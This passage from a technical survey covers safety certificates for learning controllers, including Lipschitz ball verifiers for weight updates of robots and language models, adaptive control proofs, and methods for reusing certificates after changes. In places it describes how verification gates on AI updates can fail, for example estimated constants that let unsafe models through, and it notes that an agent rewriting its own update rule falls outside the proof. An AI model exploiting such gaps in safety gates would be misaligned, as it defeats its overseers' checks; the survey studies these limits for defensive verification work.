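Another way to certify a region is to limit how much the system's behaviour can change when its weights change. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proposes this as an alternative to using classifiers to approve updates, for which the same paper proves an impossibility theorem. The *ball verifier* starts with a controller $\theta_0$ that is safe in a fixed list of scenarios. Its safety margin $m$ is the smallest distance between the system and any obstacle in those scenarios. The *Lipschitz constant* $L$ limits how far a trajectory can shift per unit of change in the weights. The verifier accepts new weights $\theta$ if

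$$\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert < r, \qquad r = \frac{m}{L}.$$

Every trajectory then shifts by less than $m$, so none can reach an obstacle. The check only requires measuring the distance between two lists of numbers.

In the scalar example, a single scenario starts at $x = 0.5$ with $k = 1$, and its state never comes closer than 0.5 to the edge of the safe set. Changing $k$ by up to 0.5 shifts each later state by no more than the change in $k$, so $L = 1$ is a valid constant and the radius is 0.5. The verifier accepts gains between 0.5 and 1.5, while the full safe range is 0.2 to 2.2.

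This is weaker than an invariance guarantee because it covers only the listed scenarios, for a fixed length of time. One of Scrivens's formulas for $L$ grows exponentially with that time, so the radius it gives shrinks towards zero for longer runs. The proof also assumes that one controller runs for the whole scenario, so changing controllers partway through would need a further argument.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested the method on a simulated robot that had to avoid three obstacles. Its controller had 240 weights and a margin of 0.326. The constant was estimated as 2.5 times the largest sensitivity seen in a sample of changes, which gave a ball of radius 0.0073. All 200 random controllers inside the ball were safe. A check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for a simulation. The verifier accepted all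 500 updates in a test run, but only because those updates were tiny. Updates about 30 times larger, the size used in the other experiments, would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of landing in the ball.

Scrivens also calculated constants analytically for controllers with 84 to 17,408 weights, and again every sampled controller in the balls was safe. These constants were much larger than the estimates. For the largest controller, the analytic radius was about 770 times smaller than the estimated one. The calculation follows the original controller's trajectories, so a complete proof would also need to bound how the sensitivity changes elsewhere in the ball.

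### Ball chaining

*Ball chaining* lets the weights move further by verifying a new controller near the edge of the current ball and building another ball around it. This requires a full safety check for each new ball, but none for the updates in between. All of the chaining experiments used estimated constants.

With ten balls in a row, the simulated robot's performance rose by 10.4%, and its weights moved about 3.5 times the radius of the first ball. In the run that Scrivens reports in detail, its margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050, so the later balls were smaller. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the margin grew from 2.88 to 5.61. But "safe" there meant an average reward of at least $-20$, so the safety requirement and the goal of training were largely the same.

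When Scrivens added physical obstacles to the arm's workspace, the margin shrank almost to zero. In one of five repetitions, the verifier accepted 6 unsafe controllers in 400 checks. It can't accept any if the margins and constants are valid, so at least one of those estimates was wrong even though it looked cautious.

The language-model tests also rely on estimates. Both used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model fixed. For GPT-2, Scrivens counted a model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. All 50 models sampled inside the ball were safe, but the experiment capped the radius at 2.53, while the margin and constant would have given about 97. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the formula gives a safe radius.

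Scrivens ran 200 training steps on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters. The ball check accepted 158 of them, and the other 42 all passed a safety test with ten adversarial prompts. The weights ended 234 times the ball's radius from where they started. When the test used 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 tests, and the final model was unsafe. Either the ball check accepted an unsafe step or training continued from a model that had failed a test.

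The margin in these runs was the share of prompts that the model passed. This share jumps whenever an answer changes from safe to unsafe, so it has no Lipschitz constant, unlike the distance to an obstacle. Scrivens describes the experiment as a test of the mechanism, not of whether the prompts adequately measure safety.

### How much room a region leaves

Interval bounds and Lipschitz constants both tend to become too loose in deep networks. Interval bounds treat neurons as if they could all take their worst values independently. Suppose $h$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two neurons compute $3h$ and $2h$, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The true result is $h$, which has a range of width 0.2, but the interval calculation gives $[0.5, 1.5]$, which is five times as wide. Repeating the pattern once makes the range 25 times too wide.

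Errors in early layers pass through more of the network, so a box can allow very little change there. Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling warn that early layers can become effectively frozen, leaving the learner to adapt mainly through the last few. Anisimov and colleagues note that their algorithm could use existing methods that bound a network's output more tightly, though these take more computation. Lipschitz bounds also leave little room for change. Scrivens derives a formula for $L$ in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but the resulting balls have room for only about three or four update steps for a model the size of GPT-2 and two for a 7-billion-parameter model.

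Even an exact region may contain no policy that does well on the new task. SafeAdapt's theorem doesn't guarantee one, which may partly explain why its success rate was 88% on the largest Frozen Lake grid, where the other methods reached 100%. Sometimes the old requirement and the new task conflict, as with the scalar growth factors of 1.2 and 3.5. In other cases a good and safe policy exists, but it lies outside the box because the search covered only weights near the current ones. A developer can't easily tell these two cases apart by searching inside the box. Computing a new region around the latest weights may give the learner more room, but it requires a new proof each time.

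## Can the learning rule be certified together with the system it controls?

Certifying a region of weights is hard partly because the proof has to cover every network in it, including many that training would never reach. If the learning rule is known in advance, a proof only has to cover the changes that this rule can make. Control theorists do this by treating the policy's parameters $\theta$ as part of the state:

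$$\dot x = f(x, \pi_\theta(x)), \qquad \dot\theta = g(x, \theta)$$

The dots denote rates of change, and $g$ is the learning rule. The equations of this enlarged system stay fixed while the policy changes, so a single certificate can cover the whole learning process.

*Adaptive control*, which grew out of work on aircraft autopilots in the 1950s, certifies the learning rule and the system it controls together. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, recount that an early method, the MIT rule, adjusted the controller in whichever direction reduced the current error. This could make the system unstable, so engineers began to choose a Lyapunov function first and derive the learning rule from it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes constructing such functions as a central concern of adaptive control, a field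 with thousands of papers over the past three decades.

### Deriving the rule from the certificate

Take a plant (the system under control) with dynamics $\dot x = ax + u$, where $a$ is an unknown constant. The controller is $u = -\hat k x$, which stabilises the plant if $\hat k > a$. The learning rule is $\dot{\hat k} = \gamma x^2$, where $\gamma > 0$ is the learning rate, so the gain $\hat k$ rises whenever the state is away from zero. For any constant $k^*$, let

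$$V = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(\hat k - k^*)^2}{2\gamma}.$$

Its rate of change is

$$\dot V = (a - \hat k)x^2 + (\hat k - k^*)x^2 = (a - k^*)x^2.$$

This learning rule is chosen to make the terms with $\hat k$ cancel. For any $k^* \ge a$, $V$ never rises. We can't compute $V$ for $k^* = a$ because $a$ is unknown, but we don't need that value for the proof.

Since $V$ never rises, both $x$ and $\hat k$ stay bounded. The gain $\hat k$ grows at the rate $\gamma x^2$, so it never falls, and because it is bounded, it converges to a limit. The integral of $x^2$ over all time is therefore finite, and $x$ converges to zero.

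With $k^* = a$, $V$ stays exactly constant, which gives the whole path:

$$x^2 + \frac{(\hat k - a)^2}{\gamma} = x_0^2 + \frac{(\hat k_0 - a)^2}{\gamma}.$$

Suppose $a = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, and the system starts at $x = 0.5$ with $\hat k = 0$. The state grows until $\hat k$ passes 1, when it peaks at 1.12, and then shrinks to zero while $\hat k$ rises towards 2.12.

As an estimate of $a$, 2.12 is more than twice the true value, but it is high enough to stabilise the plant. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that adaptive control can guarantee good behaviour without accurate learning. Accurate learning requires *persistent excitation*, meaning that the signals keep varying enough to reveal every unknown parameter. Here the signal dies away as the controller succeeds, and if the system started at $x = 0$, the controller would learn nothing.

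The state also left the safe set $|x| \le 1$ before it converged. The certificate allows this because it limits the state and the error in $\hat k$ only in combination. As the gain improves, the second term of $V$ shrinks and the first can grow.

### Staying safe while learning

Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, address this problem by subtracting the learning error from the safety margin instead of adding it to a measure of distance. Let $h(x) = (1 - x^2)/2$, which is positive inside the safe set, and let

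$$H = h(x) - \frac{(\hat k - a)^2}{2\gamma}.$$

Their method chooses the controller and the learning rule so that $H$ never falls. In the scalar example, this gives the same controller and rule as before. If $H$ starts at or above zero, it stays there, and since $h$ is at least as large as $H$, the state never leaves the safe set. The designer can ensure a safe start by knowing a bound $c$ on the initial error and learning fast enough:

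$$\gamma \ge \frac{c^2}{2h(x_0)}.$$

With $c = 1$ and $x_0 = 0.5$, the learning rate $\gamma$ must be at least 1.33. At $\gamma = 4$, the state peaks at 0.71, well inside the safe set.

The drawback is that this is as strict as a Lyapunov condition, since the controller may never choose an action that would reduce $h$ if the current estimate were correct. But Taylor and Ames show by counterexample that adopting the looser condition of an ordinary control barrier function can be unsafe here. They take $\dot x = \theta + u$ with $\theta$ unknown and the same safe set. Under the looser condition, the state and the estimate enter a cycle that takes the state out of the safe set. The looser condition depends on $h$, which the controller can measure, but the guarantee depends on the smaller $H$, which it can't measure.

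Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, make the looser condition safe by applying it to a smaller set. If the error in the estimate never exceeds $\vartheta$, the state must satisfy $h(x) \ge \vartheta^2/(2\gamma)$. With $\vartheta = 1$ and $\gamma = 4$, this means $|x| \le 0.87$, and the state can move freely within that range. Raising $\gamma$ to 100 extends the range to $|x| \le 0.995$. Reducing $\vartheta$ to 0.2 with $\gamma$ still at 4 gives the same range. Lopez and colleagues prefer to reduce $\vartheta$, because a large $\gamma$ makes adaptation very fast, which causes problems in practice.

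Their method reduces $\vartheta$ by keeping a set of possible parameter values and using each measurement to rule out values that could not have produced it. The set never grows, so the permitted range of states never shrinks and the guarantee still holds after each update. The guarantee requires a valid bound on the measurement noise, since otherwise the method could rule out the true value. In a simulated aircraft manoeuvre with a limit on how fast the nose could pitch up, the pitch rate peaked at 97.9% of the limit, and the ranges for the two unknown parameters had shrunk by 63% and 90.5% by the end.

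Later work relaxes other restrictions. Lopez and Slotine (2022), in *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions*, build a family of barrier functions that covers every possible model, select one using the current estimate, and adjust the learning rate as the system runs to preserve the guarantee. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) proves that its safe set stays invariant without requiring persistent excitation, and that its controller always has at least as many permitted actions as one designed for worst-case parameters.

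### Rohrs's counterexample

All of these proofs assume that the model has the right form and that only some of its parameters are unknown. In the early 1980s, Rohrs and colleagues showed that adaptive controllers with valid stability proofs could become unstable if this assumption was slightly wrong. In simulations published in 1985, they applied a controller designed for a simple plant to one with fast dynamics that the model left out.

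The scalar example can fail in a similar way. Keep $a = 1$, add a constant disturbance of 0.5, and give the motor two successive lags of 0.1 seconds. For a fixed gain, the loop is now stable only if the gain is between 1 and 16.2. The disturbance holds $x$ at about $0.5/(\hat k - 1)$, so $x$ never reaches zero and $\hat k$ never stops rising. With $\gamma = 4$, the gain passes 16.2 after about 20 minutes. By then $x$ has shrunk to about 0.03, so the controller seems to be improving until it becomes unstable. The resulting oscillations make $\hat k$ rise even faster, and since this rule can't lower the gain, the system doesn't recover.

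Adaptive systems whose parameters can both increase and decrease may show *bursting*. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe how the parameters drift until the loop starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides new information, the parameters readjust, and the system stays calm until the next burst.

Engineers responded by adding corrections to the learning rule. One is *leakage*, which pulls the gain back towards zero:

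$$\dot{\hat k} = \gamma(x^2 - \sigma \hat k).$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$, the gain in the example settles at about 3.6. However, $x$ no longer converges to zero, even without a disturbance or lags. When $x$ is small, the gain decays until it just balances the plant's growth, and the state settles 0.1 away from its target.

Another correction is *projection*, which keeps the parameters within limits chosen in advance. A cap of 10 on $\hat k$ would prevent the instability here, but an engineer has to know enough about $a$ and the motor to choose that cap. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) calculates suitable limits for a class of unmodelled dynamics, proves that they keep the whole system bounded, and demonstrates them on Rohrs's counterexample.

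A third solution leaves the learning rule unchanged and supplies persistent excitation. Annaswamy and Fradkov summarise a result showing that the system stays bounded if the excitation is large enough relative to the disturbance. This requires deliberately keeping the plant in motion, which may conflict with the purpose of controlling it.

Corrections such as leakage also change what the certificate proves. With a bounded disturbance, $V$ falls everywhere outside some bounded region but may rise inside it. The state and parameters therefore remain bounded but may not converge.

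### Learning rules for deep networks

In the scalar proof, the unknown terms cancel because $a$ multiplies a quantity that the controller can measure. The hidden-layer weights of a neural network affect its output nonlinearly, so for a long time most proofs covered only networks with a single hidden layer, or deep networks in which only the last layer followed a Lyapunov-derived rule. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Residual Neural Network (ResNet) Adaptive Control* (2024), from Warren Dixon's research group, credits the group's earlier work with the first such rules for every layer and extends them to residual networks, which have shortcuts between layers.

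In these designs, a network $\Phi(x, \theta)$ estimates the unknown part of the dynamics, and the controller subtracts the estimate. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2024) uses rules such as

$$\dot{\hat\theta} = \operatorname{proj}\big(\gamma\, \Phi'^{\top} e - \gamma\sigma\hat\theta\big),$$

where $e$ is the difference between the actual and the desired state, $\Phi'$ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights, and "proj" stands for projection. The second term is leakage. If the "network" is just $\hat k x$ and the target is zero, the first term becomes $\gamma x^2$, as in the scalar example.

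For a deep network, the cancellation is only approximate. Suppose a network has one weight in each of two layers, so its output is $w_1 w_2 x$. If both weights should be 1 but are currently 0, the output is wrong, but its derivative with respect to either weight is zero, so the rule changes neither weight. The proof treats such leftover errors as a disturbance that an ordinary feedback term in the controller has to compensate for. Projection keeps the weights bounded, which limits the size of the disturbance as long as the state is bounded too.

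Researchers have since extended this approach in several directions:

- **Learning the dynamics:** *Simultaneous Online System Identification and Control using Composite Adaptive Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural* (2023) notes that earlier rules respond only to the tracking error and primarily aim to reduce it, rather than to learn an accurate model. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) also learns from stored measurements, so the system doesn't have to keep generating informative signals.
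- **Exploration:** *LyLA-Therm* (2025) adds random noise to the weight updates. Its guarantee is probabilistic and covers both the tracking error and the error in the weights.
- **Larger architectures:** *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) applies the approach to transformers.

*Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) explains that the analysis still rests on a first-order approximation of the network, and that symmetries between weights can prevent the data from determining the weights. In the two-weight network, for instance, doubling $w_1$ and halving $w_2$ does not change the output.

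### Controllers that are stable for every weight vector

Another option is to design the controller so that every weight vector gives a stable closed loop. The certified region is then the entire weight space, so stability does not depend on the training algorithm.

The method comes from the *Youla parametrisation* of the 1970s, which describes every controller that stabilises a given linear system. The method starts with a base controller that is already stable and a model that predicts the next measurement. The learned part of the controller reacts only to the differences between the model's predictions and the actual measurements.

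Take the discrete-time system $x^+ = 1.2x + u + w$, where $w$ is a disturbance, and let the base controller be $u = -x$. If the model is exact, each surprise equals the latest disturbance. Let the learned part add an action $v$ equal to $-q$ times the latest surprise:

$$x^+ = 0.2x + v + w.$$

Since $v$ depends on past disturbances and not on $x$, no value of $q$ can make this loop unstable. If the learned part depended on the state instead, with $v = -qx$, the loop would be unstable for any $q$ above 1.2.

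In practice, a neural network with memory replaces $q$, and this network must be stable. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) introduced a class of networks that are stable for all parameter values. A simple analogue is a memory cell $m^+ = \tanh(\theta)\,m + \text{input}$. The factor $\tanh(\theta)$ is between -1 and 1 for any real $\theta$, so the memory always fades. *Youla-REN* (2021) combined these networks with the Youla parametrisation for uncertain linear systems.

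*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to nonlinear systems with incomplete measurements. It compares the method with *residual* policies, which add a learned network to the same base controller but let it react to the measurements directly. In one experiment, some residual policies seemed stable during 100-second training runs but diverged in longer tests. The Youla policies remained stable throughout and came close to the optimal cost. In another experiment, doing nothing had the lowest cost but would have made the system unstable. The Youla policy reduced the cost while keeping the system stable, even though the cost function didn't reward stability.

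The guarantee weakens if the model is wrong, because the surprises then depend partly on the controller's own actions. If the true growth factor in the scalar example is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the loop is stable only for $q$ between $-7$ and 10. Barbara and colleagues handle such errors by limiting how strongly the network can react. When they tested this on balancing a pole of unknown mass, the system stayed stable over the whole range of masses, while the residual policy became unstable for light poles. They also show that in nonlinear systems with incomplete measurements and unknown disturbances, two runs that start differently may not converge to each other, although the effect of the disturbances stays bounded.

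A bounded state may still be unsafe. In the exact-model example, if the disturbances have magnitude at most 0.1, $q = 100$ gives a stable loop whose state can reach 12.6. For a state that starts at zero to stay within $|x| \le 1$, $q$ must be between $-7$ and 7.4. Guaranteeing invariance therefore limits the weights again, even when guaranteeing stability does not.

These results cover controllers whose weights are fixed while the system runs. Since switching between stable loops can cause instability, Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, allow an update at state $x$ only if

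$$\Gamma\,(G + 1)\,|x| \le r_i.$$

$\Gamma$ and $G$ are the *gains* of the plant and the new controller, the most each can amplify a signal, and $r_i$ is a budget for the $i$-th update. For example, with $\Gamma = 2$ and $r_i = 0.5$, the new controller's gain can be up to 4 at $|x| = 0.05$, but only 0.25 at $|x| = 0.2$. When $|x|$ is 0.25 or more, the system has to keep its old controller and wait for $|x|$ to shrink.

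If the budgets have a finite total, the system remains stable after any number of updates. A lifetime allowance for certificate increases similarly limits the total risk under random disturbances. The theorem also assumes that the disturbances have a finite total size. If they continue forever, the state may stop shrinking while the budgets keep falling, and the system may eventually be unable to update.

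### The rule for change has to be fixed

Every method in this section fixes part of the design before the system starts. Adaptive control fixes the learning rule, because the calculation of $\dot V$ uses the rule's exact formula. The always-stable designs allow any training algorithm, but they fix the base controller, the predictor and the formula that turns weights into a controller. Saccani and colleagues also fix the test that each update must pass.

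Changing the learning rule can void a certificate even if the new rule is also stable. In the first example, with $k^* = a = 1$, the safe set $|x| \le 1$ contains every state with $V \le 0.5$. At $x = 0.5$ and $\hat k = 0$, a learning rate of 4 gives $V = 0.25$, so the system is safe. If an engineer then lowers the rate to 1, $V$ jumps to 0.625 and $x$ later reaches 1.12, outside the safe set. Both rules make the state converge, but switching between them violates the handover condition, which now applies to the state and the parameters together. A schedule of learning rates planned in advance can be part of the certified system, but an agent that rewrites its own update rule may produce a rule that the proof does not cover.

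## What can be reused when a changed system must be certified again?

A change can fall outside what the earlier proofs cover, for example when a new policy leaves its certified region, a floor gets wet, or someone puts a pallet in a robot's path. The developer can build a new certificate the same way as the first, but this may take hours even for a small system. Most changes leave part of the old proof still valid. Reusing that part can make recertification a thousand times faster, though sometimes it barely helps.

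### The cost of starting again

The standard way to build a neural certificate is *counterexample-guided synthesis*, the loop of training and checking that Zhi and colleagues use. A forerunner is *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020), which trained the controller together with its barrier certificate. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) also train both networks in the loop and add states near each counterexample to the training data.

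Their test case was a simulated spacecraft that had to dock with another while obeying a speed limit that tightened as it got closer. The certificate $V$ covers arrival as well as safety. It is at most $\beta$ at the start and higher than $\beta$ in unsafe states. From any state with $V \le \beta$, $V$ falls by at least $\epsilon$ per step until the spacecraft docks. They used $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$, so a fall of one unit could take ten million steps, and the proof guarantees arrival without giving a useful limit on how long it takes.

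Checking gets slow because the networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, so each neuron has two cases. The controller had 40 hidden neurons and the certificate had 60. The decrease condition evaluates the certificate at both the current state and the next one, so the check involves 160 neurons and up to $2^{160}$ combinations of cases. Verifiers rule out most combinations in large groups, but the worst-case time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

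Mandal and colleagues gave each attempt 12 hours. Plain certificates succeeded in only one of 25 attempts, for the smallest of five starting regions. Fixing the certificate's values by hand in the goal and unsafe states made the task easier, because the network only had to learn values for the remaining states. With those values fixed, all five attempts succeeded when the spacecraft started within 2 metres of its target in each direction, taking 1.9 hours on average. At 3 metres, two of five succeeded, and at 4 metres, none did.

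They covered more distant starting positions by reusing finished certificates. For positions up to 4 metres away, they trained a new controller that only had to bring the spacecraft safely into the region already certified for 3 metres, where the old controller takes over. This extra stage took 45 minutes on average and succeeded in all five attempts. Five such stages covered 11 metres in 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest attempt at each stage.

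### When the dynamics change in a known place

The wet warehouse floor is a favourable case for reuse because the change affects only one room. In VeRecycle, the method of Lutz and colleagues, a certificate $C$ guarantees that the robot reaches its target safely with probability at least $\rho$. It satisfies three conditions:

- $C$ is at most 1 in the starting states.
- $C$ is at least $1/(1-\rho)$ in the unsafe states.
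- Until the robot reaches its target, $C$ falls by at least some fixed amount per step on average, except in states where it is already at least $1/(1-\rho)$.

Now suppose the dynamics change in an unknown way inside a known region $R$, and let $m$ be the lowest value of $C$ in that region. If $m \ge 1$, the highest probability that the old certificate can still guarantee, whatever happens inside $R$, is

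$$\min\left(\rho,\; 1 - \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

If $m$ is below 1, the certificate guarantees nothing.

This probability holds even if every visit to $R$ counts as a failure. Outside $R$ the robot moves as before, so $C$ still falls on average. $C$ starts at 1 or less and must reach $m$ for the robot to enter $R$. By Ville's inequality, $C$ reaches $m$ with probability at most $1/m$.

A robot that freezes as soon as it enters $R$ shows why the certificate can't guarantee more. Once it freezes, $C$ stays constant, which breaks the third condition unless the exception applies. For a new guarantee $\rho'$, the exception covers all of $R$ only if $m \ge 1/(1-\rho')$, so $\rho'$ can be at most $1 - 1/m$.

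In the warehouse, one policy takes the robot between two rooms with a guarantee of 0.88. After a change in a third room, the guarantee falls to 0.70, which corresponds to $m \approx 3.3$. The new guarantee requires neither retraining nor knowledge of how the robot moves on the wet floor.

Only the lowest value matters, so damage in several places doesn't add up. If a second spill affects a room where $C$ is at least 5, the guarantee stays at 0.70, because the first spill already limits it more than the second would. The proof also covers a policy change confined to a known region, because it assumes only that the closed loop is unchanged elsewhere. Retraining a neural network rarely confines the changes to such a region, but a developer could write a patch that does.

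Lutz and colleagues also considered a robot that crosses the whole building by following a different certified policy between each pair of rooms. Its usual route led through the affected room, so the guarantee for that route dropped to zero. An alternative route still had guarantees of 0.88, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.62 for its four parts, which multiply to about 0.34. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route with the highest guarantee if the length of each part is the negative logarithm of its probability.

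Across 63 combinations of task and affected room, training a new certificate from scratch took 15 minutes on average, and VeRecycle reduced the computation about a thousandfold. For complete routes, VeRecycle's average guarantee was 0.38, compared with 0.20 for training from scratch. Training that started from the old certificate reached 0.42 and took about a tenth as long as training from scratch.

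VeRecycle performs poorly when the certificate has low values in places the robot never goes. The three conditions don't require high values in a distant room, so a spill there can lower the guarantee without making the robot any less safe. A developer who expects local changes could train for high values in such rooms from the beginning.

### When a new obstacle appears

The same formula also applies to a new obstacle, because the proof already counts every visit to $R$ as a failure. But if the obstacle blocks the robot's usual path, $m$ is low and little or no guarantee remains. The policy then has to change, at least near the obstacle.

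Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old policy and the old barrier certificate $B$ everywhere outside it. Inside the box, a local policy and a local certificate $B_{\text{new}}$ apply. $B_{\text{new}}$ must be at most zero wherever the system can enter the box and positive on the obstacle, and it must satisfy the decrease condition under the local policy. The complete certificate is

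$$V(x) = \begin{cases} B(x) & \text{outside the box} \\ \alpha B_{\text{new}}(x) & \text{inside the box} \end{cases}$$

where the positive constant $\alpha$ puts the two functions on a common scale.

A form of the handover condition applies at the border of the box. For steps into the box, the highest value of $V$ after the step must be no more than $\lambda$ times the lowest value before it, where $\lambda$ is the constant in the decrease condition. A matching condition applies to steps out of the box. These conditions are stricter than safety requires, since any crossing that ends with $V \le 0$ is safe.

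The box has to include every state from which the old policy would step onto the obstacle. In the scalar example with $k = 1$, the next state is $0.2x$, and an obstacle occupies the states from 0.05 to 0.15. The old policy moves every state from 0.25 to 0.75 onto the obstacle, so a box that ends at 0.35 is too small, whatever policy applies inside it. A box from 0.04 to 0.76 is large enough. Inside it, a gain of 1.2 takes the state directly to zero, past the obstacle.

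The repair has up to three stages, each slower and more flexible than the one before:

1. Keep the policy and change only the last layer of the certificate network. The conditions are then linear in the unknown weights, so a linear program can find a solution or prove that none exists for this policy and grid. A safety margin accounts for the states between grid points.
2. If there is no solution, the linear program returns the smallest total violation. The algorithm adjusts the local policy to reduce this number and solves the program again, until the violation is zero or time runs out.
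3. If that fails too, train a new policy and a new certificate, but only inside the box.

Lv and colleagues tested this on four small control systems, adding five obstacles to each, one after another. The table compares the repair times with the time taken to retrain the policy and certificate for the whole state space. Retraining had a limit of two hours.

| System | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, each later obstacle |
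|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14–15 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11–54 s |
| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 28–29 s |
| Pendulum | failed | 932 s | 83–86 s |

Full retraining failed for every later obstacle, so it succeeded in only 3 of the 20 cases. In those three, repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster, an average of 17.3. The later repairs were fast because each could start from the certificate of the previous repair, and the first stage was usually enough. On the mountain car and the pendulum, the first two stages always ran out of time if they started from the original certificate.

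Keeping the policy safe reduced its average reward, which after five obstacles was 16.2% below that of the original policy. Boxes built with 0.6 times the default margin failed on all four systems. On the pendulum, using 1.4 times the default margin required retraining inside the box, which took 863 seconds instead of 14.5.

Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield. On B1 with three new obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times in 200 runs and took 573 seconds of computation in total, while the three repairs took 96 seconds. A shield is still the better choice for an obstacle that soon disappears. The repair method assumes that the robot knows exactly where the obstacle is and that its model of the dynamics is still correct.

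### When the policy changes

After a policy update, only the decrease condition needs a new check. This check involves a neural network that closely resembles one the verifier has already analysed, and *incremental verification* is designed to exploit that resemblance.

Many exact verifiers use *branch and bound*. They first compute a rough lower bound on a quantity that must not be negative. If the bound is negative, they pick a ReLU neuron, treat its two cases separately and compute a tighter bound for each. Repeating this produces a tree of cases, and the proof is complete when every leaf has a non-negative bound. Verifiers spend much of their time bounding cases that they then have to split further.

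In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) save this tree and reuse it to verify the updated network. Their program, IVAN, starts with the final cases of the old proof and splits them further only where necessary. It also removes splits that helped little the first time. In their small worked example, verifying the updated network requires calculating nine bounds when starting from scratch, five with the old tree and three with the shortened one.

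IVAN uses the old tree to guide the search but still computes every bound for the new network. A tree that fits badly therefore slows the search but can't lead to a false proof.

The experiments used a simple kind of update, rounding a network's weights to save memory. For one classifier of handwritten digits, verification was 4.4 times faster than starting again when the weights were rounded to 16 bits, and 2.0 times faster when they were rounded to 8, which changes the network more. For aircraft collision avoidance networks, the speedups were 9.5 and 3.1 times. In the best single case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Reusing the unshortened tree sometimes made verification slower than starting again, as it did for one network with 8-bit weights.

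If only the last layer changes, Ugare and colleagues can calculate a size limit for updates, within which the verifier can reuse the old tree without new splits. This limit is the safety margin in the old proof divided by a measure of how sensitive the output is to the weights. Scrivens's ball verifier uses the same kind of ratio.

Another approach reuses intermediate results instead of the search. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) explains that FANC, a tool from 2022, transfers bounds from one network's proof to approximate versions of that network. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying idea of a *template*, which is a box of possible neuron values at some layer, together with a proof that the rest of the network behaves correctly for every value in the box. For a new set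 of inputs, the verifier computes the possible values up to that layer. If they all lie inside the box, the existing proof covers the remaining layers.

The saving depends on how early in the network the template applies and how often it fits. In a seven-layer network, a template that applies after the second layer and fits 60% of the checks saves 43% of the work. At the same fit rate, a template after the fifth layer saves only 17%. The work of building and comparing templates reduces both savings.

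Das and colleagues also explain why templates sometimes fail altogether. Bounds become loose at neurons that could be either on or off, and a template that covers many sets of inputs has to allow for every neuron that is uncertain in any of them. If these neurons differ a lot between the sets, the template becomes too loose to prove anything. Their program estimates in advance whether templates will help and skips them if not, which made verification 1.13 times faster on average than an earlier template method.

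*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* covers a different situation, where the network stays the same but the question changes. It reuses *conflicts*, which are combinations of neuron cases that the solver has already ruled out. This could help when a new obstacle appears but the policy and certificate networks stay the same.

These savings are much smaller than VeRecycle's because a weight update usually changes the policy a little almost everywhere, whereas a spill affects one room. The verifier therefore has to look at every case again. In their experiments, Ugare and colleagues and Das and colleagues also verified networks in isolation. A decrease condition involves the policy, the dynamics and the certificate together, so a speedup for one network may not carry over to it.

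If the old certificate fails the check, the developer can still use it as the starting point for training a new one. Lutz and colleagues measured the tenfold saving from this approach after a change in the dynamics, but there is no obvious reason why the approach would be useless after a policy change. The verifier's counterexamples also show which states need attention.

### Noticing the change, and control in the meantime

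A spill or an obstacle, unlike a policy update, can void the guarantee while the system is running. The system then has to detect the change and stay safe until a new certificate is ready.

A simple monitor compares each new state with the model's prediction. Suppose the model of the scalar system allows for disturbances of up to 0.05, and the growth factor rises from 1.2 to 2.1 while $k$ stays at 1. The prediction is now wrong by $0.9x$, so even without any actual disturbance, the monitor raises an alarm once $|x|$ exceeds 0.056. From there the state grows by 10% per step and takes about 30 steps to leave the safe set. But the monitor detects an error only after it has happened. If the change occurs at $x = 0.95$, the next state is 1.045, which is already outside the safe set, so the system also needs to keep some distance from the edge.

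If the noise follows a bell curve, no single measurement can rule out the model. A monitor can instead compare the model with an alternative over many measurements. It divides each measurement's probability under the alternative by its probability under the original model, and multiplies these ratios together. The product starts at 1 and, if the original model is correct, stays at 1 on average. By Ville's inequality, an alarm that sounds when the product reaches 100 then has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding, however long the monitor runs.

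Some errors in the model leave the certificate valid. If the growth factor fell to 0.9, the model's predictions would be wrong, but $x^2$ would shrink faster than before. A monitor that tracks the certificate's value would correctly raise no alarm, though it can check only the states that the system visits.

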